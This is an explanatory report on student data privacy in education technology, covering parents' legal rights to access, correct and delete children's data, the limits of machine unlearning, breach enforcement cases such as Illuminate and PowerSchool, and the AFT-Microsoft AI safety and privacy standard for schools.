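A parent who finds a vendor's name will probably look at its privacy policy next. Nair and Greenstadt, of New York University, scored the policies of 48 education platforms and interviewed 12 people who build, study or use such products. Two coders gave each platform up to two points on each of five dimensions, reading only what they could reach within one or two clicks of the homepage, about as far as most parents would go.

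| Dimension | What earns two points | Average score | Platforms with two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Specific types of data, and limits on collection | 1.81 | 79% |
| Sharing with other companies | Named partners or subprocessors | 1.46 | 44% |
| Children and consent | The law, the company's practice and a section on children | 1.05 | 38% |
| AI and automated decisions | Named AI features, with an account of training or decisions | 0.90 | 23% |
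| Accountability and breaches | A named contact, a timeline and a security standard | 1.07 | 19% |

The platforms' average total score was 6.29 out of 10. A third of them (16) disclosed nothing meaningful about AI although their products visibly used it. On accountability, 73 percent earned the middle score, typically for providing a general email address, using vague wording about breaches or claiming "industry-standard" security. Parents can therefore usually learn what data a company collects, but much less about what it does with the data afterwards.

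Only 18 of the 48 platforms serve US K-12 students, so these percentages do not describe US schools specifically. Those 18 scored highest, averaging 7.47, against 5.50 for US higher education and adult learning and 4.77 for Indian schools and exam preparation. They scored significantly better on children's consent, which COPPA and FERPA cover, but had no comparable lead on AI or accountability. Nair and Greenstadt conclude that companies improve where a rule is specific and enforceable. This is plausible, but a site for adult learners has little reason to discuss children's consent, so the audience may explain some of the difference. The coders also agreed least often on AI and accountability. A zero means only that they found nothing within reach.

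The interviews suggest why so many policies are thin. Nair and Greenstadt contacted about 100 people, and the 12 who took part included a district technology director, a data scientist at a large nonprofit, the co-founder of a former start-up and two interns. All of them thought privacy was important, but their organisations put it off until after the pilot, the next funding round or the launch. The co-founder planned to treat security as "a second base layer" once the pilots were under way. A product manager described having to show what return privacy work would bring.

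The reasons for delay differed. Schools, nonprofits and small companies often lacked staff, money or expertise. Some commercial companies had an incentive to wait because their products included detailed tracking of students. Developers relied on the default settings of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and schools relied on the vendor's documents, so each could assume someone else had dealt with privacy. Users reported confusing screens but rarely complained about privacy, so managers could conclude that nothing was wrong. Students may be harmed years after a company has benefited from the delay.

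Twelve interviews can suggest how this happens but not how often. Three more people could not take part because of confidentiality or compliance rules, and no large commercial platform was directly represented. Nair and Greenstadt recommend that a company complete a one-page summary before it releases any feature to students, covering the data collected, who receives them, whether anyone keeps them or trains a model on them, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The company could use this page to answer many of a parent's questions. A company that has never traced its own data will struggle to honour the rights to see, correct and delete them.

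### To see

Under FERPA, a school must let a parent inspect her child's education records within 45 days of her request. It may not charge for finding the records, and it need only provide copies if she could not otherwise inspect them, for instance because she lives far away. It must also respond to reasonable requests for an explanation of the records. This duty could matter a good deal with AI, because a parent who reads that her child's estimated mastery of fractions is 8 percent may ask where the number came from, and few schools could tell her without asking the vendor.

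The right covers only education records, and whether those include chat logs is open to dispute. AI tools also create data that a search under the child's name will miss. If a teacher asks a chatbot how to help "the boy in third period who freezes when he reads aloud", the message doesn't name him and is stored in the teacher's account. Unless someone looks there, the school will unknowingly give the parent an incomplete file. Illinois partly addresses this problem by letting parents inspect their child's data whether the school, the state or a vendor holds it.

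When a parent of a child under 13 asks a company directly, eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* requires the company to describe the types of personal information it collects from children and, after checking that the person asking is a parent, let them review what it has collected from their child. The rule sets no deadline for responding. It also exempts many nonprofits, so a parent's rights over data from Khan Academy's tutor probably depend on the district's contract and state law.

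When a school has consented in the parents' place, FTC guidance gives the right of review to the school. *FTC Continues to Update COPPA FAQs* (2015), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the guidance calls only for someone to "consider the feasibility" of letting parents review the data.

European law gives families a broader right. Under the GDPR, anyone can obtain a copy of the personal data that a controller holds about them, normally within one month. The controller must also explain why it uses the data, who has received them and how long it will keep them. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exam answers of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script, and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. US law has not settled the equivalent question for schoolwork, which *Owasso* left open.

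### The Austrian decision on Microsoft 365 Education

The clearest test of this European right in a school came from Austria, where a secondary school used Microsoft 365 Education, a package that includes Word and Teams. In August 2023 a student's father asked for all the data that the software processed about her, and Microsoft referred him to the school. According to noyb, the Vienna privacy group that represented the family, the school could provide only minimal information because it could not see what Microsoft held.

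In June 2024 the group filed a complaint against the school, the regional education board, the education ministry and Microsoft. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled against all of them except the regional board, which had played no part in choosing or running the software.

The main dispute was over who had to answer. The GDPR puts this duty on the controller. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was the schools' processor and that the US parent company was only a subprocessor. The authority accepted that Microsoft may act as a processor when it only provides the software. But it found that Microsoft also used data for its own purposes, including "business modelling" and "energy efficiency", and was a controller for those uses. The school and the ministry were joint controllers for using the software.

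Neither the school nor the ministry had known which cookies the software placed on students' devices, or how much Microsoft used the data for its own purposes. At a hearing in January 2025, ministry officials could not explain what "business modelling" meant. Microsoft did not attend. It sent a list of cookies in February, and the authority questioned its representatives in April. The authority ruled that the list did not answer the father's request because nothing in it related to the girl. It also held that companies must explain their use of data especially clearly when the person concerned is a child.

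The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to hand over the missing data and explain its business purposes in understandable terms. Microsoft also had to disclose whether it had passed the girl's data to other companies, including LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising-technology company Xandr. All three appeared in technical logs the family submitted. The school and ministry had ten weeks because they would need information from Microsoft. The authority rejected their lack of access as an excuse and pointed out that Microsoft had to help them.

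Microsoft appealed in November 2025, and noyb's log of the case, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, still listed it as pending in early 2026. noyb (2026) reported that, in a second decision, the authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using tracking cookies on the pupil's devices.

The decision shows that a regulator can make a supplier answer a family even when the school cannot. But the process is slow. A child who was ten when the father made his request would have been twelve when the authority ruled. The AFT-Microsoft standard has the same division of roles that caused the delay in Austria. A vendor that is a controller must give families a clear way to ask what it has collected about their child, while one that is only a processor must "reasonably assist" the district in answering. The agreement describes Microsoft as a processor.

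### To correct

A parent can ask a school to amend an education record that is inaccurate, misleading or in breach of the child's privacy. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing before someone who has no direct interest in the result but may be a school official. The parent can present evidence and bring a lawyer at her own expense. If she loses, she may add a statement to the record, and the school must include it whenever it discloses the disputed part.

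The Education Department treats this as a right to correct factual errors, not to challenge judgements. A parent can use the hearing to show that a teacher recorded a B as a D, but not to argue that an essay deserved an A.

An inferred label is harder to classify. Suppose an AI tutor marks the girl with dyslexia as weak on unlike denominators because she misread a question. If her parent asked for a correction, the school could reply that the label is an assessment, like a grade. The parent could answer that no teacher made the judgement, and that "weak" is misleading when it rests on one misread question. The parent's argument seems better, since FERPA lets parents seek correction of misleading records as well as inaccurate ones, but no court seems to have decided the point.

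Winning the hearing might change little. If the vendor removes the word "weak" but keeps the misread answer, the software may label the girl weak again unless the vendor also discards that answer or resets its estimate of her skill. Unlike a wrong birth date, which a clerk only has to correct once, a wrong inference can keep coming back until someone corrects the data or formula behind it.

Companies that received the old label may also keep it. The GDPR generally requires a controller to tell earlier recipients about a correction, while FERPA does not. Illinois requires a school or vendor to correct an error within 90 days, but only if the error is factual. In Nowak, the Court of Justice held that the European right of correction does not let a candidate change wrong answers after an exam, though it would apply if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

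Memory files are easier to correct because they usually consist of plain sentences. If a boy mentions his sister's dyslexia and a chatbot saves "has dyslexia" about him, he can see the mistake at once. The AFT-Microsoft standard would let him erase the entry, but it does not require a way to edit it.

### To delete

FERPA gives parents no general right to have records deleted, and it bars a school from destroying records while a parent's request to see them is outstanding. However, under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the federal special-education law, parents of a child with a disability can require a school to destroy personal information it no longer needs to educate the child. The school may keep a permanent record of basic facts such as grades and attendance, and it can comply by removing the child's identifiers from the rest.

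COPPA's right to deletion is stronger. A parent can order a company to delete her child's personal information and refuse any further collection. The company may then stop serving the child, which is a serious problem if the class uses the product every day. Deleted information must be irretrievable "in the normal course of business", which seems to leave room for backup copies.

The right may not extend to what software infers from a child's own answers, because the Federal Trade Commission left it unclear whether COPPA covers such inferences. A consumer group had argued that parents should be able to delete a company's assumptions about a child if disclosing them could cause embarrassment, stigma or discrimination.

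Since April 2026 companies must also post a written retention policy online that gives a timeframe for deletion, and they may never keep a child's information indefinitely. However, each company chooses its own timeframe. The law firm Fenwick's guide *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* explains that the period may begin when the child last uses the service or when a subscription ends, if the company has a business need to keep the data. If the period begins at last use, it might not start for six years for a child who logs in every week from age six to twelve.

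State laws mostly let schools decide when student data is deleted. California's SOPIPA requires a vendor to delete student information when the school or district asks, not when a parent does. Illinois has a similar rule, but lets a parent consent to the vendor keeping the data.

The AFT-Microsoft standard also gives the district control over deletion. A vendor must permanently delete data from its active systems within 180 days of the district's request and clear its backups on a cycle of no more than 180 days. If the second period starts only when the first ends, a backup copy could last almost a year after the request. The vendor may keep data longer if a law or court case requires it, or for safety and security.

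Court orders can override deletion on a large scale. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order affected consumer accounts until late September, but not the enterprise and education versions.

Companies may also delete one copy of a child's data and keep another. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of what children said to its Alexa voice assistant after parents deleted the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle. An AI tutor can store a student's remark as a recording, a transcript, a line in a memory file and an inference about the student, so a deletion request needs to cover all four.

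In Europe, the right to erasure usually does not apply where a school needs the data for a public task. The Austrian authority considered ordinary school use of Microsoft's software lawful and ordered the deletion only of data from cookies that were not technically necessary. It also required full disclosure to the family before the deletion, because they could not have examined the data afterward.

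### Why deletion does not change a trained model

If a company has trained a model on a pupil's essay, deleting the file does not change the model. A toy model with one parameter shows why undoing the training is difficult. The parameter starts at 0, and each text moves it halfway towards that text's value. The pupil's essay has a value of 10, so it moves the parameter to 5. The next text has a value of 4 and moves it to 4.5. Without the essay, the parameter would have ended at 2, so subtracting the 5 that the essay added would not undo its effect.

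The company could try to remove the essay's effect by subtracting the 5 that it added, which gives −0.5. But if the model had been trained without the essay, the second text would have moved the parameter from 0 to 2. The essay changed the parameter's starting point for the second text, so the two effects are now mixed. Training a large language model mixes the effects of billions of passages across billions of parameters.

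Researchers call the attempt to remove such effects machine unlearning. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the essay, which can cost many millions of dollars. To reduce this cost, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 equal parts, removing one essay means retraining one model, about 5 percent of the work. But each model learns from less data, which can make the combined predictions less accurate.

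Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text, but they did poorly in early tests. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods. Most at least partly stopped models from repeating the texts word for word, but only one avoided serious leaks about whether a text had been in the training data. The methods often made the models worse at other tasks. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21 percent of what they should have forgotten, and 83 percent after a common form of compression, apparently because the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

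A copy of a child's essay in a vendor's database is usually a greater risk than a model trained on it, because the copy is much easier to read or steal. But deleting the essay does little for a family that objects to the training itself, because the company can't easily undo the training. For that family, a ban on training, like the one in the AFT-Microsoft standard, is more useful than a right to delete.

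A regulator can avoid the technical problem by ordering a company to destroy the model, as the FTC has done in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. In 2022 it set a similar requirement for the maker of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. In 2023 it required Edmodo, a classroom platform, to destroy models built with children's data collected without valid consent from parents or schools.

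None of these orders involved a large general-purpose language model, which would cost far more to replace. The orders punished unlawful collection, so a parent whose school validly authorised the collection could not demand the same remedy. COPPA also does not let individual parents order a company to destroy a model.

### One request, with dates

Suppose a mother writes to her school district on 11 January 2027 to ask what the class chatbot has stored in its memory about her ten-year-old son, and to have it erased. The chatbot is a Microsoft educational product. The district has added the AFT-Microsoft standard to its contract, asked for the memory controls and left memory switched on.

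| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The mother | Asks the district for her son's memory file and chats, and for their deletion |
| By 25 February 2027 | The district | Lets her inspect the records, within FERPA's 45 days |
| 1 March 2027 | The district | Switches off memory and tells Microsoft to delete the data |
| By 28 August 2027 | Microsoft | Deletes the data from active systems, within 180 days |
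| By 28 August 2027 or 24 February 2028 | Microsoft | Clears its backups, depending on when their 180 days begin |

These are the latest dates, and the memory file could be deleted much sooner. The standard requires that users can see, in plain language, what the tool has saved about them, erase it permanently, and turn memory off without losing the tool. Under the standard, the parent of a child this young is expected to work through the district. A helpful teacher could do all of this with the boy and his mother in a few minutes. They should read the file before erasing it, since the district is not allowed to destroy records that the mother has asked to inspect.

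The mother might find three lines: he has dyslexia, he likes football examples and he gets upset before tests. Deleting them does not delete the chats they came from. If the chats remain and someone later turns memory back on, the tool may be able to write the same lines again, so she should ask for both to be deleted. She can also ask the district to get Microsoft to confirm the deletion in writing.

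Some data would remain after the final deadline. Microsoft may keep telemetry, which should no longer identify the boy, and any messages it still needs for safety or security. It must also keep logs of its employees' access to the data for at least 180 days. The request to Microsoft does not cover copies held elsewhere, such as a transcript a teacher downloaded or a screenshot a monitoring company took. If Microsoft has kept its promise not to train on student data, no generative model will have been trained on the chats.

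The result depends heavily on where the boy typed. Without the standard in its contract, the district would still have to show the mother any education records within 45 days, but deletion would depend on the terms of its contract and on state law. If he had used a consumer chatbot at home, she would write to the company. If the company knew that he was under 13, COPPA would let her demand deletion but set no deadline for it, and the company could close the account. In Austria, the school would normally have to answer by 11 February, and Microsoft would have to answer for its own uses of the data if the authority's ruling survives the appeal.

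The district could also have set the chatbot to delete each conversation when the session ends, as the National Academy for AI Instruction intends to do for its own use of such tools. If memory had been off as well, the chatbot would have stored nothing, and the mother could have had her answer the day she wrote, but she would have had no way to check what it had told her son.

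## Who enforces the promises: contracts, regulators and courts

The laws, contracts and pledges that protect student data differ greatly in who can enforce them when a school or company breaks them. Parents can complain about almost anything but can rarely sue unless they can show that they lost something.

| Protection | Parent | District | State | Federal agency | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
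| FERPA | Can complain, not sue | Must comply, and can drop a vendor | No direct role | Education Department | Orders to change; in theory, loss of federal money |
| COPPA | Can complain, not sue | Can complain | Attorney general can sue | FTC | Fines, deletion of data and models |
| State student-privacy laws | Usually can only complain | Usually can only complain | Attorney general or education department | None | Penalties, security requirements |
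| General law on negligence and privacy | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue under consumer law | FTC, for unfair or deceptive practices | Damages, settlements, orders |
| Voluntary pledge | Can complain | Can complain | Can sue if the company misled people | FTC, on the same ground | Orders to stop misleading people |
| District's contract with a vendor | Usually cannot enforce it | Can cancel or sue | None | None | Termination, damages |
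| AFT-Microsoft standard | Probably cannot enforce it | Can enforce it once it is in the contract | None | None | Termination, damages |

### FERPA and COPPA

A school that breaks FERPA risks losing its federal education money, but the family whose records it mishandled cannot sue under the law. The Supreme Court decided this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). Doe was a student at Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, and was training to be a teacher. A university employee overheard a conversation accusing him of sexual misconduct and reported the accusation, with his name, to the state office that certifies teachers. The university then refused to vouch for his character, which he needed to be certified. A jury awarded him more than $1.1 million, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation, but the Supreme Court's ruling overturned the FERPA part of the award.

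The Supreme Court reversed the FERPA award by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress wrote FERPA to tell the Secretary of Education which schools to fund, not to give individual students rights they could enforce in court. The law also applies to a "policy or practice" of releasing records, so a single careless disclosure may not violate it.

A parent can instead complain to the Education Department within 180 days. Its privacy office may investigate and tell the school what to change, and the department can withhold federal money if the school refuses. A district that spends $16,000 on each of its 10,000 students and gets a tenth of that from the federal government would lose $16 million a year, much of it meant for poor and disabled children, possibly over one leaked file. The department seems never to have imposed this penalty for a privacy violation,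 probably because it would hurt the students the law protects.

The department has one direct power over vendors. If a company improperly passes on a school's records, the department can bar the school from giving that company access to more records for at least five years, but the company can keep serving every other district.

The privacy office has limited capacity. In 2018 the department's inspector general found a large backlog of unresolved FERPA complaints. In March 2025 the department announced that it would cut its workforce by about half, and it closed its Office of Educational Technology, which had advised schools on digital tools. The Student Privacy Policy Office survived, but its most prominent investigations since then have been about whether schools hide students' gender identity from parents, as in the California dispute. After the Canvas breach, the department sent Instructure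 a letter, which carries no penalty.

COPPA has a stronger enforcer in the FTC, which can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. State attorneys general can sue too. Fines still depend on what a company can pay. In its 2023 case against Edmodo, a classroom platform, the FTC suspended a $6 million penalty because the company could not afford it. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general. This power matters for high schools because, unlike COPPA, it covers data about students of any age.

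### Illuminate Education

The Illuminate Education case shows how state and federal enforcers can respond to a breach, and how long they take. Illuminate's software tracks students' attendance, grades, behaviour and mental health. An intruder had access to its data between 28 December 2021 and 8 January 2022, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Key takeaways from California, Connecticut and New York's $5.1M settlement* (2025). The FTC said the breach affected 10.1 million students.

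The intruder who breached Illuminate Education used the login of an employee who had left years earlier. California's investigators found that Illuminate had not cancelled former employees' logins, monitored for suspicious activity on accounts, or secured its backups separately from its live databases, so the intruder reached both. The stolen data included race, disability status and coded medical information. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws* lists these findings, along with false statements in the company's privacy policy. The FTC's complaint also alleged that a contractor had warned Illuminate about weaknesses in January 2020, and that the company took almost two years to tell some districts about the breach.

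On 6 November 2025 the attorneys general of California, New York and Connecticut announced that Illuminate would pay $5.1 million. WXXI News' *NY, other states settle with educational tech firm over data breach* (2025) gives the number of students in each state. Insurance Journal (2025) reports California's share, and Russell's *Educational Software Co. to Pay State $1.7M* reports New York's. Those shares leave about $150,000 for Connecticut.

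| State | Students affected | Payment | Payment per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
| Connecticut | Nearly 30,000 | About $150,000 | About $5 |

The settlement money goes to the states, so the students get none of it. More than half of the 10.1 million students lived in states that were not part of the settlement. The penalty, about a dollar per student, is small for a company with a large owner. Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) identifies Illuminate as a subsidiary of Renaissance Learning.

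The settlement's other terms probably matter more. Illuminate must cancel former employees' logins, monitor for suspicious activity and protect its backups. It must also tell California's justice department about breaches of student data and remind districts to review the data it stores for them, including what they could delete.

The FTC announced its own proposed order on 1 December 2025. It required Illuminate to delete data it did not need, follow a public schedule for how long it keeps the rest, and tell the FTC when it reports a breach to another government body, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025). The agency strengthened the order after public comments and approved it on 5 June 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird reports. The privacy group EPIC had asked for tougher limits on what Illuminate may collect and keep,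 and says in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) that the final version includes many of its recommendations. The order also bars the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices or how quickly it reports breaches, according to StateScoop.

The FTC's order includes no fine because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek penalties if Illuminate violates the order. The final order came about four years and five months after the breach.

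The settlement was also the first action under Connecticut's student privacy law and under California's law on K-12 vendors (SOPIPA, which the state now calls KOPIPA). For more than a decade after California passed that law, companies had little evidence that anyone would enforce it.

State laws have more effect when they let families sue. An Illinois law on biometric data allows people to claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Families used it to sue Google over voice and face recognition in its school software, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay $8.75 million without admitting wrongdoing. Although the Google case involved no data theft, that is more than Illuminate paid three states over the stolen records of 4.7 million students.

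### The PowerSchool breach in court

More than fifty class actions followed the theft of PowerSchool's records in December 2024. A federal panel sent them all to Judge Roger Benitez in the Southern District of California. On 18 March 2026 Benitez let the main claims by students, parents and teachers go ahead, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC*. The firm helps to lead the case for the plaintiffs, so it gives their side of the facts.

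The claims that survived against PowerSchool include negligence, poor training and supervision of staff, deceit, unjust enrichment and violations of three California statutes on business practices, medical information and consumer privacy. One claim, negligence per se, lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. Families can sometimes use such claims to invoke laws they cannot sue under directly, much as the Naviance plaintiffs used FERPA to support a wiretap claim.

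Benitez also let claims proceed against Bain Capital, the private equity firm that bought a majority of PowerSchool in 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Bain directed PowerSchool to move security and engineering work to cheaper contractors abroad. The hacker used the login of an employee at one of these contractors, Movate. So far the judge has decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. If a court finds Bain liable, investors in other education companies would have a reason to ask about security before cutting spending on it.

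Breach victims seem to fare better in court than parents who object to how a company uses data. The parents suing Instructure and Renaissance could not say exactly what data the companies had taken. PowerSchool's customers received letters telling them what had been taken in the breach, and some have spent money or time watching for fraud.

California's consumer privacy law also lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each after certain breaches caused by poor security, without proving a loss. If a hypothetical 500,000 Californians qualified, the minimum total would be about $50 million, or ten times what Illuminate paid. Many students would not qualify, because these claims cover only breaches of sensitive details such as Social Security numbers and medical information.

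Districts and states have also sued PowerSchool, including Memphis's school district and the attorney general of Texas in 2025. The attorney general said the breach had exposed the data of more than 880,000 Texans. A district has one advantage over a parent, because it has a contract with the company and can try to recover the cost of dealing with the breach.

### Pledges and model contracts

In 2014, as states were writing their first student-privacy laws, the Future of Privacy Forum and a software industry association launched the Student Privacy Pledge. Companies that signed it promised not to sell student data, use it for targeted advertising, or keep it longer than the school's purpose required. More than 400 companies eventually signed. The pledge was voluntary, but the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

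This threat was weak in practice. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained to the FTC that Google, which had signed the pledge, was breaking it by tracking students outside its core education products, but no public penalty followed. The forum removed Illuminate from the list of signatories in 2022, after its breach. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Illuminate's privacy policy still advertised that it had signed, and California's investigators later counted this among the company's misleading statements. The pledge therefore helped regulators a little, but only after the students' data had been exposed. The forum retired the pledge in 2025.

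Model contracts give districts privacy terms they can enforce themselves. The most widely used is the National Data Privacy Agreement, first published in 2020 by the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts, states and vendors. A district that uses it does not need its own lawyer to draft privacy terms. A vendor that signs with one district can also make a "general offer", which lets other districts in the state accept the same terms with a single signature. This spreads the cost of negotiation, which burdens small districts most.

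The 2020 version already had some of the features that made news in the AFT-Microsoft standard. It bars targeted advertising and the sale of student data, lets a district audit a vendor's security once a year, and requires notice within 72 hours of a confirmed breach. It is stricter than the newer standard on deletion, which vendors must complete within 60 days of a district's request. It is looser on product development, since vendors may use de-identified data to develop their educational products. A district with both agreements should make sure the stricter term applies in each case, which the AFT-Microsoft standard allows.

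A model contract still depends on the district to notice when a vendor has broken it and to be willing to cancel a product that teachers use every day.

### The AFT-Microsoft standard

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) published guidelines on technology in schools in 2024, but they were not binding on companies. In a speech in May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an enforceable privacy standard and a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. She and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the agreement on 7 September and announced it two days later with the union's New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). The AFT's *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'* presents the agreement as a response to the lack of federal and state rules.

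Microsoft's agreement is with the National Academy for AI Instruction, the union's teacher-training centre, and no district is a party to it. Microsoft has promised the academy that it will offer the standard's ten principles to every US district, but they reach a school only when its district adds them to its own contract. From 1 November 2026 districts could do this without renegotiating or renewing that contract.

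*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect everywhere on 1 November, whether or not a district acted. But the signed text applies the principles to customers that have "opted in", and Microsoft's fact sheet describes them as terms that districts can add. Unless Microsoft has changed every contract without announcing it, a district that did nothing in November probably has no right to enforce them. According to a Microsoft executive in Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States.

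**Audits.** The standard requires Microsoft to hold or pursue independent certifications, including SOC 2, an auditor's report on whether a company's security controls worked over a period, and ISO certificates for security, privacy and AI management. Microsoft does not yet have the AI certificate and aims to get it by 31 December 2027, almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. Outside experts must also try to break into its systems every year, and Microsoft has 30 days to fix any serious flaws they find. The academy can request the full reports, and the public can see summaries and past security incidents on a web page. A district therefore relies on auditors hired by Microsoft, which is normal in the industry and much better than a vendor's general assurance that its security is good.

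Microsoft must notify a district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, even if it does not yet know the details. PowerSchool took ten days to tell districts about its breach, a week longer than this rule would have allowed. The rule would not have helped much in the ETS case, because the 72 hours start only when the company learns of a breach, and ETS did not notice the intruder for four months. The district is still responsible for telling families.

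Under the standard, Microsoft must fix most violations within a "reasonable" time that depends on how complex and risky they are, with no fixed deadline. While Microsoft is working diligently on a repair, the academy cannot expel it from the standard merely because the repair is unfinished. If the two sides disagree, senior representatives must first try to settle the matter. The academy or a district can skip these steps and ask a court for an immediate order if students face continuing serious harm or Microsoft is training AI on their data unlawfully.

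If a serious violation continues, the academy can revoke Microsoft's participation and announce this publicly, normally after giving the company five business days to comment. Microsoft must then report its removal on its web page. A district that has added the standard to its contract can cancel and seek damages.

The right to damages may be of limited value to a district. The standard gives a district whatever remedies its contract and the law already provide, and software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover. Suppose a district pays $40,000 a year under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. If a breach affects 20,000 students, and letters and identity protection cost $6 per student, the district spends $120,000 and recovers a third of it. If Microsoft instead trained a model on students' chats, the district might struggle to show any financial loss. A district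 can ask for a contract that sets a fixed payment for each violation, which would solve both problems.

A district would also have trouble discovering such a violation, because it cannot see what data went into a model. The best evidence would be a statement signed each year by a Microsoft officer, which Microsoft gives the academy only on request. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have funded the academy with $23 million over five years, so the main enforcer depends on the companies it would have to discipline. The union has its own reasons to be strict, since a scandal would embarrass its members and Weingarten has staked her reputation on the agreement. An enforcer without industry funding would still be more convincing.

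### The limits of the standard

The agreement lasts for two years, until September 2028, and continues only if both sides renew it in writing. Microsoft can leave earlier on 60 days' notice. If the agreement ends, the bans on selling student data and training on it remain permanently in force, but a district that has not yet added the other terms could lose the chance to do so.

The standard excludes general-purpose software, which makes up much of what schools buy from Microsoft. Students write many of their essays in Word and message their teachers in Teams, and the Austrian family complained about a package that includes both. Whether an AI assistant inside such a program counts as an educational product may depend on how Microsoft markets it. A district should ask for a list of covered products before it signs.

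Families get the weakest rights. Microsoft published the plain-language guide it had to give them on 2 December 2026, four days before its deadline, but the agreement does not let families or other third parties rely on it. If the guide were misleading or out of date, only the academy could complain, and its only remedy would be the process of notice, discussion and repair. The same restriction applies to an independent study that Microsoft must fund within a year on how well its tools work for different groups of students.

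A parent might try to enforce other parts of the standard. Contract law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a promise made for her benefit, and the preamble says the agreement exists because "children come first". Her lawyer could also argue that there would have been no need to exclude third parties from two sections if they were already excluded from the rest. Microsoft could answer that the standard expressly gives districts and the academy the right to enforce it. Courts are also usually reluctant to let outsiders sue on government contracts, so the parent would probably lose.

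### Critics and other signatories

In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay, the group behind the campaign for a five-year pause, praised the agreement's limits on data collection and its ban on training. But its director, Josh Golin, argued that schools are in no position to enforce contracts with a company like Microsoft and that regulators should do it. He wants Congress and the states to set industry-wide rules that attorneys general and families could enforce in court. He also pointed out that students who use a company's AI in class may go on using it at home, where the agreement does not apply.

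More broadly, he worries that schools will take good privacy terms as evidence that the tools are good for children. That seems reasonable, since a vendor can handle data perfectly and still sell a tutor that teaches badly. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" because her main concerns were learning and well-being, which a privacy contract can do little about.

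The signatories agree with part of this criticism. Weingarten wants the standard in law and supports the bans in New York and Los Angeles. She essentially answers Golin that schools already use these tools and cannot wait for Congress. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that companies have a special responsibility until lawmakers act. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, argues that the right to cancel and claim damages gives districts bargaining power they lacked. This is probably true for districts with good lawyers, and the standard at least saves other districts from writing their own terms.

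Anthropic became the second company to sign, on 10 November 2026. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) reports, from the union's announcement, that the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) also reports that it covers existing agreements. If so, Anthropic's version is clearly better than Microsoft's, because a district does not have to ask. But Anthropic's signed agreement also refers to customers that have opted in, so a cautious district would get written confirmation that it is covered.

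The standard requires an agreement between the company and an educational entity, so a teacher's individual Claude account seems to fall outside it. Anthropic's district version partly solves this. According to Anthropic, when a district joins, teachers who signed up with its email domain move into accounts the district manages.

Some critics object to the union's closeness to the companies. Before Anthropic signed, NEPC republished an essay that mocked Weingarten for working with the company on a "Gold Standard" while Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload student rosters. The union could reply that the negotiations gave it influence, since Anthropic changed that advice in August.

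OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a similar agreement, but no report of a signature had appeared by early December. Google's absence matters more because it is the largest supplier of technology to US schools, and a district that uses Chromebooks and Google's classroom software gains almost nothing from a contract with Microsoft. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Weingarten contacted Google before announcing the Microsoft deal, but Google did not tell reporters whether it would offer similar terms. In the same article, Golin argued that the standard will work only if all the large AI companies sign.

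### Pending law

In *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, Weingarten and Smith (2026) argued for privacy rules and warned that time to act was running out. Unions and large technology companies rarely want the same regulation, but Microsoft has a commercial reason to support it, because a law would impose on Google the costs that Microsoft has already accepted.

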